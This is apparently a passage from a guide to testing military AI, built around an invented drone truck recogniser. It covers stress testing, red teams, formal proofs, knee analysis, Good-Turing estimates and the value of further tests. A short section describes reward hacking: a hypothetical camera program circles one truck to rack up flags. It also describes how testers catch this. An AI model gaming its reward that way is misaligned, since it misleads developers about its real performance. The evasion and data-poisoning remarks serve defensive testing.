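where each s is a state of the simulation, each a is a disturbance such as a gust, P is the probability of the whole sequence, and E is the set of failures. Suppose a drone crashes if three events occur together, each with a probability of one in ten, and also crashes after a single event with a probability of one in 100,000. If the three events are independent, their combined probability is one in 1,000, so the method should return that sequence.

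The search works like a game in which a program chooses the disturbances at each step of a simulation and tries to make the system fail. The program earns a bonus if the simulation ends in failure and otherwise loses points according to how far the system stayed from failing. It also loses points for improbable disturbances, so through reinforcement learning it gradually gets better at causing likely failures. The program must be able to reset the simulator, advance it a step and check for a failure, but it doesn't need access to the system's internal workings, so the method suits software whose vendor doesn't disclose them.

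Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, which warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They started from 100 realistic encounters between two aircraft and let the program control how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The program found near-collisions in 18 encounters, with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. Several happened because the system told a pilot to climb and the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot then began climbing towards the other aircraft from below.

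The 18 per cent is not a failure rate, because the program was steering the pilots towards near-collisions. A study of nearly six million simulated encounters estimated that, with a later version of the system, about one in 5,700 would result in a near-collision. Lee and colleagues point out that the other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe, because the search may have missed possible near-collisions. Some of the failures were also unrealistic. In one group, pilots first manoeuvred against the system's instruction, which real pilots do not normally do.

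Adaptive stress testing rewards a program for finding failures, so the program will find the easiest ones. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed that, on driving software, the method tends to find crashes that no driver could have avoided and to find the same types repeatedly. They found a wider range of failures by building knowledge of driving into the search. Realistic simulators are also slow. In *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021) searched a crude simulator first and then adapted the failures to a detailed one. This took significantly fewer steps in the detailed simulator than searching it directly.

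One variant is particularly useful for models that developers keep retraining. Lee and colleagues ran two simulators side by side, one with the new system and one with the old, and rewarded the program for making only the new one fail. A team could use this as a regression test that looks for new faults, in addition to repeating old trials. However, no standard package of such methods exists. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes research on driving software as enormous but still fragmented.

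### Red-teaming

Search programs vary only the factors somebody has listed. A red team, whose job is to make the system fail by any means its rules allow, can think of others. A former truck driver on the team might ask whether the invented recogniser works on a truck with its bonnet up for repairs, a condition no engineer had listed. The team needs enough time, access to the system, and members who did not build it. It produces a list of failure modes, with instructions for reproducing each one.

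Red teams also imitate an enemy, who can change what the sensor sees, interfere with data on the way to the model, or corrupt the training data. Seif and colleagues describe evasion attacks, in which somebody alters the input so that a system fails to detect it. These failures need separate treatment because their frequency depends on what the enemy knows. A pocket that fills 0.1 per cent of the envelope is a minor nuisance if trucks end up in it by chance, but an enemy who can create those conditions at will could hide every truck, so the team has to protect its list of findings.

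When testers have no access to the model inside a system, the Department of Defense suggests red-teaming in simulation to find its worst behaviour. But the results depend heavily on who is on the team and give no estimate of how often the system will fail. If the team finds nothing in a week, the system may be sound, or the team may not have thought of the right tests. A reader can judge which only if the team has recorded everything it tried.

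### Formal methods

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a whole class of inputs cannot cause a particular failure, whereas every method so far runs the system on examples. Suppose a tiny recogniser calculates a score of 2a − b from two brightness measurements and flags an image if the score exceeds 0.5. If a can vary only from 0.6 to 0.7 and b from 0.3 to 0.5, the lowest possible score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.7. This calculation proves that the recogniser will flag every image in that range, which no number of trials could do.

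Real networks are much harder to verify because many of their units switch on or off depending on the input, and each extra unit can double the number of combinations that a proof has to cover. The Department of Defense cites a tool called Neurify that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 units, which is orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model. Most proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers, and the errors can build up. When a tool fails to find a proof, we may not know whether the property holds, although some tools return a counterexample, which is a valuable test case.

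A proof is also only as useful as the property it establishes. A team can write "no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent" as a formula and perhaps prove that such changes never hide a particular truck, but nobody has an exact formula for "the same truck in snow". Formal methods are therefore more promising for small networks with a few measured inputs, such as one that steers a drone away from obstacles, and for the conventional software around a learned model. For example, it may be quite feasible to prove that a weapon's control program never fires without an operator's confirmation.

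### Reward hacking

Some failures come from the goal that developers set in training. The Department of Defense compares this to an office that rewards workers for the number of forms they process and gets sloppy forms. A model can score well on its training reward without doing what the developers wanted, which is called reward hacking.

Suppose a program steers the invented drone's camera, and in training it earns a point for every image that the recogniser flags. It might learn to circle the first truck it finds and collect 40 flags an hour, when a proper search would have found 12 different vehicles. A test that counted flags would give this behaviour a high score. To catch it, testers need a measure that the developers did not use in training, such as the number of different vehicles found, and should look for runs with a high reward but a low score on that measure. The developers could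 then award a point only for each new vehicle. The testers would have to search again after retraining, because the program may exploit the new reward too.

### From failures to causes, fixes and stated limits

Suppose the searches confirm that the recogniser finds only six trucks in ten between 380 and 420 metres. The Department of Defense lists five reasons why a system with AI in it may fall short in its mission, and each suggests a different check:

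| Possible cause | Check for the pocket near 400 metres |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative training data | Count the training images taken at each height |
| A flawed decision algorithm | Train a different type of model on the same data |
| Bad information reaching the algorithm | Give the model the original photographs, before compression |
| Poor integration with the rest of the system | Compare the model's log with the flags on the analyst's screen |
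| A poor plan for how people use it | Watch whether analysts dismiss correct flags |

Retraining would be a waste of time if the fault were in the compression or the display. Pairs of nearly identical cases with different outcomes help to narrow the search. In one of Mullins's pairs, the underwater vehicle completed its mission but broke a safety rule in one scenario, and failed its mission but obeyed the rule in the other. The start time and the order of the survey areas were the same in both, and the vehicle never went near most of the obstacles that had moved. The remaining explanation was the time window for transmitting data. When the window was shorter, the vehicle gave up sooner on finding a way round a barrier, which saved fuel.

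For images, explanation tools can suggest where to look for failures. A saliency map shows which pixels most affect the output. If it highlights the shadows beside the trucks, the recogniser may be relying on shadows. The team can test this by editing the shadows out and measuring recall again.

Suppose the count shows that the developers had almost no training images from between 380 and 420 metres. To check whether this gap caused the low recall, they add 500 images from those heights and retrain the system. Recall at those heights rises from 0.60 to 0.88 on new test images. They also retrain a second copy with 500 extra images from other heights, and its recall near 400 metres is only 0.61. Without the second copy, they could not tell whether the improvement came from filling the gap, from having more data of any kind, or from chance differences between training runs.

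A failure can also have several causes, and correcting one leaves the others in place. The Department of Defense cites an analysis of two accidents involving self-driving cars run by Cruise, one of which left a pedestrian with life-threatening injuries. The analysis found weaknesses at four levels. No state standards governed the cars' design and operation, their neural networks could not predict the knock-on effects of events such as a pedestrian stepping in front of another vehicle, their maps had the wrong number of lanes, and testing had not covered all the safety-critical conditions.

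After any fix, the team runs its regression tests and searches again around the old failure, since retraining may have shifted the failure to nearby conditions instead of removing it.

If the developers cannot fix a failure in time, the team can state it as a limit that operators can act on. A drone crew cannot act on a warning that "performance may degrade in blurred images". The boundary for blur may be as low as 2.8 pixels, so the team sets the limit at 2.5 to leave a margin. If the camera's exposure lasts 1/500 of a second and each pixel covers 2 centimetres of ground, a drone flying at 25 metres per second moves 5 centimetres during the exposure, which blurs the image by 2.5 pixels. The crew's speed limit is therefore 25 metres per second. At half the height, each pixel covers only 1 centimetre, and the speed limit falls to 12.5 metres per second. Software can also measure the blur in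 each photograph and mark those over the limit as unsearched, so that an analyst does not assume a road is empty because the system flagged nothing there.

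## Finding the knee of a curve

When a test team varies blur, altitude or any other condition across a range, it gets a curve, and the knee is the region where that curve bends sharply. On a curve of performance against stress, the knee is roughly where performance begins to collapse. On a curve of benefit against money, data or testing time, it is roughly where each further increase begins to add much less benefit. The knee depends only on the shape of the curve, whereas a failure boundary also depends on the pass mark.

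### McNamara's knee

The best-known military example of a knee comes from nuclear planning. In the 1960s, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had to decide how many warheads the United States needed to deter a Soviet attack. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked in his Systems Analysis Office, later described the reasoning in their book *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book gives its main figures. If 100 one-megaton warheads reached the Soviet Union in retaliation, they would kill 15 per cent of the population and destroy 59 per cent of industry. With 200, the figures would be 21 and 72 per cent. More warheads would do more damage, but the added damage would diminish sharply relative to the expense.

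McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues (2001), in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, reproduce a longer table of McNamara's, which rests on slightly different estimates. It assumes that the Soviet population has limited protection from fallout:

| Warheads delivered | Population killed | Industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 45% | 79% |
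| 1,600 | 49% | 80% |

Going from 400 to 800 warheads destroys only another 3 per cent of industry. McNamara explained that each extra warhead would fall on a smaller city, and that beyond about 850 warheads the targets would have fewer than 20,000 people.

The curve did not determine how many warheads were enough. McNamara decided that the ability to destroy 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry would deter an attack, and Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Enthoven and Smith calling this his judgment. By their book's figures, 200 delivered warheads would be enough to do that. But according to the magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, his staff planned for 400 megatons from each of three forces: bombers, land-based missiles and submarines. William Kaufmann, who had advised McNamara, said in 1996 that the policy was primarily "a device to try to fend off the Air Force". The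 curve helped with this because it measured damage to cities. Destroying hardened missile silos takes many more warheads, so a curve of silos destroyed would have bent at a different point.

The damage estimates were also uncertain. When McKinzie and colleagues modelled an attack on Russian cities by the 192 warheads of one submarine, they estimated about 18 million deaths if everyone was in a reinforced-concrete building and about 54 million using a model of mass fires. Errors that large in the damage plotted on the vertical axis can easily move the curve's knee.

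Conventional programmes use the same reasoning. *Cost Capability Analysis* (Delsing, 2015) describes an Air Force process for finding where a small cut in capability, such as an aircraft's top speed, would save a lot of money. Knee analysis does not seem to be an established recommendation for military AI, at least under that name. The methods for locating a knee come mainly from computing, where engineers use them, for example, to choose the size of a memory cache.

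### Curvature

Mathematicians measure how sharply a curve y = f(x) bends by its curvature:

k = |f″| ÷ (1 + f′²)^(3/2)

Here f′ is the slope and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. A straight line has zero curvature and a circle of radius r has curvature 1/r, so a tighter bend gives a larger k. The usual definition of a knee is the point where k is largest.

This definition has a serious flaw for testers, because curvature depends on the units. Suppose extra flights to collect training images would improve the invented recogniser, and after x days the developers have achieved this share of the possible improvement:

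B(x) = 1 − e^(−x/10)

Every seven days of flying closes about half of the remaining gap. The curvature is largest on day 0 if the team writes the benefit as a fraction from 0 to 1, but at about 26.5 days if it writes the same benefit as a percentage. Decisions about flying should not depend on which scale the team uses.

### The Kneedle algorithm

Kneedle gets round the problem of units by rescaling the curve before it looks for a bend. It works in four steps:

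1. Smooth the data, to reduce the effect of random error.
2. Rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting the smallest value from each number and dividing by the range.
3. Measure how far each point lies from the diagonal that joins the two ends of the curve.
4. Take the point with the largest distance.

Software usually also checks that the distance then shrinks by a minimum amount, so that a slight wobble does not count as a knee. The *API Reference* for kneed, a free Python implementation, describes a sensitivity setting that lets users control this check.

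To apply Kneedle to blur, the test team repeats the earlier sweep on 200 new images, this time from 0 to 6 pixels in whole steps. Since recall falls as blur rises, the diagonal runs from the top left of the chart to the bottom right:

| Blur (pixels) | Recall | Scaled blur | Scaled recall | Height above the diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.15 |
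| 2 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For example, the scaled recall at 3 pixels is (0.90 − 0.35) ÷ (0.95 − 0.35), or 0.92. The diagonal there is at 0.50, so the curve is 0.42 above it. This is the largest gap, so Kneedle puts the knee at 3 pixels. Estimating curvature directly from neighbouring points also puts the knee at 3 pixels on the scaled curve, but at 4 pixels on the original one.

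A crew that knows where the knee is can judge how much recall a small error would lose. Recall falls by 3 percentage points when blur rises from 2 pixels to 3, by 12 points from 3 to 4, and by 23 points from 4 to 5. A crew flying near the knee therefore needs a wider safety margin than one flying well below it.

Recall falls to the pass mark of 0.85 at a blur of about 3.4 pixels, just after the knee at 3 pixels. This is a coincidence, because the knee calculation does not use the pass mark. A recogniser with exactly half the recall at every level of blur would have the same knee, because rescaling removes the difference, but it would find fewer than half the vehicles even in perfectly sharp images. A report that gave only the knee would therefore not distinguish the two recognisers.

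### How the end of the chart moves the knee

After rescaling, the knee no longer depends on the units, but it does depend on where the chart ends. If the team plots the earlier curve for extra days of flying from 0 to 50 days, Kneedle puts the knee at about 16 days, when the developers have achieved 80 per cent of the possible improvement. If the team plots the same curve from 0 to 100 days, the knee moves to about 23 days, even though the flights and the recogniser are the same. By then the developers have achieved 90 per cent of the possible improvement.

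A little calculus explains the shift. The distance from the diagonal is largest where the curve has the same slope as the diagonal, which is the average slope of the whole chart. Call the end of the chart T. The knee is then where

(1/10) e^(−x/10) = (1 − e^(−T/10)) ÷ T

A longer chart includes more of the flat tail, which lowers the average slope, so the curve takes longer to flatten to that slope. For long charts, the knee is at about 10 × ln(T/10) days, so doubling the chart's length moves it about seven days later. Someone who wants more or less testing can therefore move the knee by widening or cropping the chart.

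McNamara's table has the same problem. Applied to the six rows above, Kneedle puts the knee at 400 warheads for industry and 800 for deaths. Adding a row for zero warheads and zero damage moves the knees to 200 and 400.

The knee of a sharp bend depends less on where the chart ends. If the sweep of blur had stopped at 4 or 5 pixels instead of 6, the knee would still be at 3. If it had stopped at 3 pixels, before the collapse, the point furthest from the diagonal would be at 2, although kneed would report no knee because that point fails its default check. Redrawing the chart with several different endpoints is therefore a quick way to test whether a knee comes from the system or from the range plotted.

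### Learning curves and power laws

A learning curve plots a model's error against the amount of training data, and many roughly follow a power law. Suppose the invented recogniser misses 20 per cent of targets after training on 1,000 images, and its miss rate falls in proportion to n^(−0.3), where n is the number of images. To halve the miss rate, the developers have to multiply the data by 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. They need about 10,000 images to reach a miss rate of 10 per cent and about 100,000 to reach 5 per cent.

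On ordinary axes, this curve drops steeply and then seems to level off, but the position of the apparent knee depends on the range plotted. From 1,000 to 10,000 images, Kneedle puts the knee at about 3,700. From 10,000 to 100,000 images, the curve has exactly the same shape after rescaling, so the knee moves to about 37,000. If both axes are logarithmic, with equal steps for each multiplication by ten, the power law becomes a straight line and the knee disappears.

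The benefit of more days of flying runs out, with 50 days achieving more than 99 per cent of the improvement. Under a power law, by contrast, ten times the data halves the misses at every stage. Each halving takes ten times as many images as the one before, but there is no particular number beyond which collecting more becomes pointless.

A developer with only a few early results may not be able to tell which kind of curve it has. One check is to train on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 images, fit each formula to the first three results, and see which better predicts the fourth. Even if a formula predicts it well, the pattern may not hold at 100,000 images, particularly if the later images come from different places.

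### Noise and several bends

Measured curves include random error, and the blur curve has barely enough data to locate its knee. With 200 targets and a recall of 0.78, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. If the team had measured 0.81 at 4 pixels instead of 0.78, the height above the diagonal there would have been 0.43, and the knee would have moved from 3 pixels to 4. That error would matter because recall at 4 pixels is below the pass mark. To estimate the uncertainty, the team can draw 200 images at random from its set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the knee. Doing this a thousand times gives a range to report.

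Testing at finer steps makes direct estimates of curvature worse. An error of one percentage point in a single measurement changes the estimate of f″ at that point by 2 × 0.01 ÷ h², where h is the gap between levels of blur. At the knee, where f″ is about 0.09, the change is 0.02 with steps of 1 pixel and 0.32 with steps of a quarter of a pixel, which is more than three times the true value.

Smoothing reduces noise but also rounds off the knee. Replacing each recall with the average of itself and its two neighbours lowers recall at 3 pixels from 0.90 to 0.87 and moves the apparent failure boundary from 3.4 pixels to about 3.2. Software may also smooth less than its users expect. By default, kneed joins the measured points with straight lines, which does not smooth them. It can also fit a polynomial, normally of degree 7, but with eight coefficients that polynomial can pass exactly through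 all seven points of the blur curve and reproduce their errors.

A curve can also bend more than once. Suppose a fifth of the test images show woodland, and recall there collapses from 0.90 to 0.20 between 1 and 2 pixels of blur, while recall elsewhere stays near 0.95 until 4 pixels. The overall figures might be:

| Blur (pixels) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

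Kneedle puts the knee at 4 pixels, two pixels past the point where the unit starts missing most vehicles in woodland. By default, kneed returns only the first knee it finds. On a falling curve of this shape, it searches backwards from the high-stress end, so it returns the knee a crew would meet last. Plotting woodland separately would reveal the earlier collapse.

Some programs look for all the bends in a curve. *Kneeliverse* (Antunes, Estro and colleagues, 2025) finds one knee, splits the curve there, and searches each part again unless it is nearly straight. Its main example plots how often a computer fails to find data in its cache against the size of the cache. Some bends in this curve are useful knees, where a little more cache has just cut the failures by a lot. Another is a "cliff", which comes after a flat stretch and just before a steep drop in failures. *Kneeliverse* filters out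 cliffs because they are poor places to stop, since slightly more cache would bring a large improvement.

Cliffs can occur in training too. The recogniser's recall in winter might barely change while developers add thousands of summer images, then jump when they add the first few hundred with snow. Developers whose budget ran out on the flat stretch would miss the jump. On a curve of performance against stress, the crew needs to know the point just before a steep drop. Software cannot tell these cases apart unless the user specifies which direction is good.

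Antunes and colleagues also compared four methods on a small set of artificial curves with known knees, and Kneedle's average error was slightly smaller than the others'. Real data rarely have a known knee. In another example, they used Kneedle to choose how many groups to sort 150 iris flowers into, based on petal and sepal measurements. The result was six groups, although the flowers belong to three species. Six may still be a reasonable way to divide the measurements, but it would be wrong to read the knee as the number of species.

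### Plateaus that belong to the method

A flat curve shows that more of the same input no longer helps. It does not show that the task allows nothing better, though people often conclude this. Suppose the recogniser's recall stays at 0.90 as its developers go from 40,000 training images to 60,000. The new images may all come from the same three sites, the model may have too few parameters to use them, or image compression may have removed the detail that distinguishes a military truck from a farm lorry.

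A small experiment can test each explanation. The developers can train a larger model on the same 60,000 images, or add 2,000 images from a fourth site instead of 20,000 more from the first three. The testers can also give the images to skilled analysts. If the analysts find 97 vehicles in 100, the images contain enough information and the recogniser is the limit. If the analysts also find only 90, the images may lack the necessary information, though a model can sometimes use patterns that people cannot see.

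Mistakes in labelling can create a false plateau as well, because they keep even a perfect recogniser's measured recall below 1.00.

The knee at 3 pixels of blur applies only to one version of the recogniser. If its developers trained it almost entirely on sharp photographs, retraining it with blurred copies might move the knee to 4 or 5 pixels. The team would then need to repeat the whole sweep, because testing only at 3 pixels would not show where the new knee is.

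### Comparing marginal benefit with marginal cost

Economists have a rule for spending that does not depend on how anyone draws the chart, which is to continue as long as the next unit is worth more than it costs. *Has Cost Containment Gone Too Far*, an article on health care, sets out the rule for medical services that each cost the same. The best amount comes before the point of maximum benefit, because the last few services before that point help patients by less than they cost. Beyond the maximum, extra services do more harm than good. Extra testing can also do more harm than good, for instance when a team reuses its independent images so often that developers start fitting the model to them.

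For the days of flying, let V be the value of the whole improvement and c the cost of one day. The next day is worth V × (1/10) e^(−x/10), so the team should stop when this has fallen to c:

x = 10 × ln(V ÷ 10c)

If a day costs $100,000 and the improvement is worth 100 times that ($10 million), the stopping point is about 23 days. If the improvement is worth 1,000 times that ($100 million), the stopping point is about 46 days. The curve is the same in both cases, so the stopping point can't be determined from the curve alone.

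The first answer matches the knee on the 100-day chart because of how Kneedle chooses a knee. It picks the point where the curve's slope equals the chart's average slope. That is the right place to stop only if the improvement over the chart's full height is worth the days of flying across its full width. Stopping at the knee therefore values the improvement at 100 days of flying on the 100-day chart, and at about 50 on the 50-day chart. Using a knee to set a budget assigns a value to the improvement without anyone having discussed it.

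The price put on the improvement matters more than the exact stopping point. If the improvement is worth the cost of 100 days of flying, stopping at 16 days leaves a net benefit of 64 days' worth, compared with 67 at 23 days, and few programmes would notice the difference. If it is worth 1,000 days, stopping at 23 days leaves 877, compared with 944 at 46 days, a loss of 67 days' worth of flying, or $6.7 million.

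Officials who can't put a value on finding more enemy vehicles can use the rule in reverse. On day 30, another day of flying closes about 0.5 per cent of the original gap, so it is worth its cost only if closing the whole gap is worth at least 200 days of flying, or $20 million. A commander should continue if it is worth more than that and stop earlier if it is worth less. Making that comparison is often easier than naming an exact value.

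The rule also gives a stopping point for a power law, which has no natural knee. Suppose reducing the recogniser's miss rate by one percentage point is worth 20,000 labelled images. With the learning curve above, the developers should stop at about 40,000 images. If a percentage point is worth ten times as much, they should continue to about 234,000.

On a stress curve, the cost of staying below the knee is whatever the unit gives up to do so. With the camera settings from the earlier speed limit, each extra 10 metres per second adds one pixel of blur but also lets the drone cover more ground. If it has unlimited ground to search, and vehicles are spread evenly, the number it finds per hour is proportional to speed multiplied by recall:

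| Speed (metres per second) | Blur (pixels) | Recall | Speed × recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.93 | 18.6 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.90 | 27.0 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.78 | 31.2 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.55 | 27.5 |

Of these speeds, 40 metres per second finds the most vehicles, although it is past the knee and below the pass mark. It might suit a unit that wants to find as many vehicles as possible across a province, and the commander might agree to a lower pass mark for that task. But missing 22 per cent of vehicles would be far too many for a unit checking that a road is clear before a convoy uses it, and even the speed at the knee may be too fast.

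Since the best point depends on the task, a test report should give the whole curve rather than a single knee. It should also give the number of images and the margin of error at each level, separate curves for conditions such as woodland, and the model version. If a commander later needs a recall of 0.92 instead of 0.85, staff can read a limit of about 2.3 pixels from the blur curve. If the report gave only the knee, they would have to ask the test team to rerun the sweep.

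## Deciding when to stop testing

In 1994 two professional societies held a three-day symposium called "How Much Testing Is Enough?", and its chairs thought it might have raised more questions than it answered. Wojton and colleagues reviewed the subject 25 years later and concluded that no single approach can settle the question. Test teams still have to decide when to stop. They can estimate how likely the next trial is to reveal a new kind of failure, or project how quickly failures are becoming rarer, but neither method accounts for how serious a failure would be. To include that, they can compare the cost of another test with what its result might save.

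### The Good-Turing estimate

Suppose the team runs the invented recogniser on 500 images, chosen at random from the conditions in which units expect to use it, and sorts the errors into failure modes. Some modes, such as failing to detect trucks in deep shade, appear dozens of times, while six appear only once. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next image will reveal a new failure mode by dividing the number of modes seen once by the number of images. Here the estimate is 6 ÷ 500, or 1.2 per cent.

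This works because each of the 500 images can be compared with the other 499 as if it were the next one tested. If no image shows more than one failure mode, exactly six images show a mode that is absent from the rest. The next image should therefore have about a six in 500 chance of showing something new, provided it comes from the same conditions. The team doesn't need to know how many failure modes exist. Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes, and Böhme applied it to software testing in *STADS* (2018), treating each new program behaviour as an ecologist would treat a new species.

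If 200 teams of analysts together process 25,000 images a day, 1.2 per cent means 300 images a day with kinds of failure that the testers never saw. The estimate does not measure how harmful those failures are.

The Good-Turing estimate is also imprecise. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, propose the same ratio for deciding when to release software, but it is an upper bound only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects. After 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29 per cent and the true figure 28 per cent, but the estimate was too low in 47 per cent of the samples. After 100 reports, it was too low in 11 per cent. A team that wants a safe limit therefore has to add a margin. If the recogniser got all 500 images right, the Good-Turing estimate would be zero, while the zero-failure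 formula would still allow a failure rate of up to 0.6 per cent.

The result also depends on how testers sort the errors. A tester who separates trucks in the shade of trees, buildings and clouds will count more failure modes seen only once, and so get a higher estimate, than one who groups them all as "shade". *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) raises this objection for ordinary software, where it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause. With a learned model, testers cannot settle this by finding the faulty line of code.

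The Good-Turing formula can also give too high an estimate when failures occur together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program whose hundredth run enters a rarely used region and executes about a thousand pieces of code for the first time. The formula counts each piece separately and gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once, which gives 3 in 100. In experiments on eight real programs, testers using the older formula would have wasted about seven times as much time before stopping. For the recogniser, if a single image revealed three of the six modes, the newer method would give 4 ÷ 500, or 0.8 per cent.

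Changed conditions are a more serious problem, because no adjustment to the formula can correct for them. If the 500 images came from summer flights and the unit moves north in December, the 1.2 per cent estimate does not apply to snow. An enemy who discovers that striped netting hides trucks will buy more of it, and a failure that used to affect one image in 10,000 might then affect half of them. Retraining the recogniser also makes the old estimate invalid. The team has to leave red-team results out of the calculation, as it does when measuring average performance.

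### The exponential cost of new faults

Most of the evidence on how discovery slows down comes from fuzzing, in which software feeds huge numbers of random or altered inputs to a program and checks for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed fuzzing runs on almost 300 open-source programs, totalling more than four years of computing time. They found that twice as many machines can rediscover the same known faults in half the time, so 512 machines would need less than a minute for a search that took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding new faults at a steady rate takes exponentially more effort, so each additional fault might require twice as many machines as the one before.

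The researchers estimated the results for 512 machines without running that many. They divided the recorded time of each discovery by the number of machines, assuming that the machines would share what they found instantly, so real costs would be higher.

This happens because some faults are far rarer than others. Suppose one of the recogniser's failure modes affects one image in 100, a second affects one in 200, a third affects one in 400, and so on. Each time testers double the number of images, they find about one more mode, so finding ten more takes about 1,000 times as many images. Böhme and Falk point out that the pattern would not hold if all faults were equally common.

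If the recogniser follows this pattern, the chance that the next image reveals a new failure mode is inversely proportional to the number of images tested so far. After the first 500 images, testing another 500 would reveal about four new modes, and finding the next four would take another 1,000. Reducing the chance of a discovery from 1.2 to 0.12 per cent would take about 5,000 images in total. The later modes are rarer, so finding them is worth less unless their consequences are severe.

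Later work on fuzzing is broadly consistent with this. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code the fuzzer had reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping when the fuzzer reaches fewer than 10 new branches of the code in 15 minutes.

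Researchers have also looked for ways to make testing more efficient. Practitioners whom Böhme and Falk consulted thought that improving the search would help more than adding machines. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated five ways of allocating extra fuzzing across 15 software projects. The most efficient, at about 92 fuzzing sessions per vulnerability found, concentrated on days when a statistical model predicted that code changes were likely to have introduced a vulnerability. A team testing a learned model could similarly test more after a major retraining than after a minor one.

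These results all come from conventional programs, and none shows that an image recogniser's failure modes follow the same pattern. A fuzzer's inputs also differ from real users' inputs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas observe that how often a fuzzer hits a bug depends on how it generates inputs, so its Good-Turing estimate does not measure the chance that a user will meet an undiscovered bug.

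### Reliability growth

Engineers who test vehicles and radars usually fix faults as they find them and measure how quickly failures become rarer. The Crow-AMSAA model, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army analysis agency where he worked, gives the expected number of failures after t hours of testing as

N(t) = λt^β

Here λ sets the scale and β gives the trend. If β is 1, failures arrive at a constant rate. If it is below 1, they become less frequent. The failure rate at any moment is the slope of this curve, and the mean time between failures is 1 divided by the slope:

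MTBF = 1 ÷ (λβt^(β−1))

With λ = 1 and β = 0.6, a hypothetical drone and its recogniser would improve as follows:

| Hours of testing | Expected failures so far | Mean time between failures at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.8 | 10.5 hours |
| 400 | 36.4 | 18.3 hours |
| 1,375 | 76.4 | 30.0 hours |

Dividing 400 hours by 36.4 failures gives only 11 hours between failures, because that average includes early faults that the developers have since fixed. If the unit needs 30 hours between failures, the model predicts that reaching that level will take 975 more hours of testing and repair. The programme office can then estimate what those hours would cost and decide whether the improvement is worth the money.

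The projection depends on failures continuing to get rarer along the same curve. The Department of Defense does not think that software defects or machine learning errors follow the usual failure-rate models. It expects testers to need new reliability measures and to keep a system's entire reliability history, because a single average time between failures would hide too much.

The invented recogniser, for example, might go 300 hours without a serious error while the drone flies at 300 metres, then miss fifty trucks in an afternoon after the crew raises it to 400 metres. The failure rate would have jumped without any change to the software. Retraining can also bring back old failures, so the failure rate can rise after a repair.

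Self-driving cars raise similar problems. For years, California required companies testing them on public roads with a safety driver to report miles driven and disengagements, occasions when the driver took over or the software handed back control. A smooth downward trend in disengagements is weak evidence that the software is following a reliability growth curve. If a company's cars went from 1,000 miles per disengagement one year to 2,000 the next, the company might have moved them to quieter streets, or its drivers might have become slower to intervene. It would also have updated the software many times during those two years, so the figures would not describe any one version.

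The Crow-AMSAA model may still suit the drone's engine and airframe, but for the recogniser, a fitted curve is better treated as a description of past testing than as a forecast.

### The value of another test

To decide whether another test is worth its price, the team has to estimate how much the test could save. Discovery and failure rates are not enough to decide this. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the recogniser has a serious defect, which would cost $50 million if it reached units but only $5 million to repair beforehand. A test costs $2 million, catches 80 per cent of such defects and never raises a false alarm.

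Without the test, the expected loss is 0.20 × 50, or $10 million. With it, there is a 16 per cent chance of finding and repairing the defect and a 4 per cent chance of missing it. The expected loss, including the price of the test, is

2 + (0.16 × 5) + (0.04 × 50) = $4.8 million

The test therefore saves $5.2 million on average, provided the team would repair any defect it found.

Now suppose the recogniser passes. It had an 80 per cent chance of having no defect and a 4 per cent chance of having one that the test missed, so the chance of a defect is now 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or 4.8 per cent. Whether to run a second test, equally good and independent of the first, depends on what a defect would cost after fielding:

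| Cost of a defect after fielding | Expected loss if fielded now | Expected loss with a second test |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $2.38 million | $2.67 million |
| $500 million | $23.8 million | $6.95 million |

At $50 million, the second test is not worth its cost, but at $500 million it clearly is. At the higher figure, a third test is also worth its cost if the recogniser passes the second, but a fourth is not.

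The first answer is a close call. The second test would be worthwhile if the defect cost more than about $57.5 million, or if the initial chance of a defect were 25 per cent instead of 20. Nobody knows either figure that precisely for a new system, so the team should try several values before relying on the answer. The answer also depends on the tests being independent. If the second test uses the same images as the first, it may catch only 5 per cent of the defects that the first one missed. Even at the higher cost of a defect, it would then save only about $1.2 million, less than its price.

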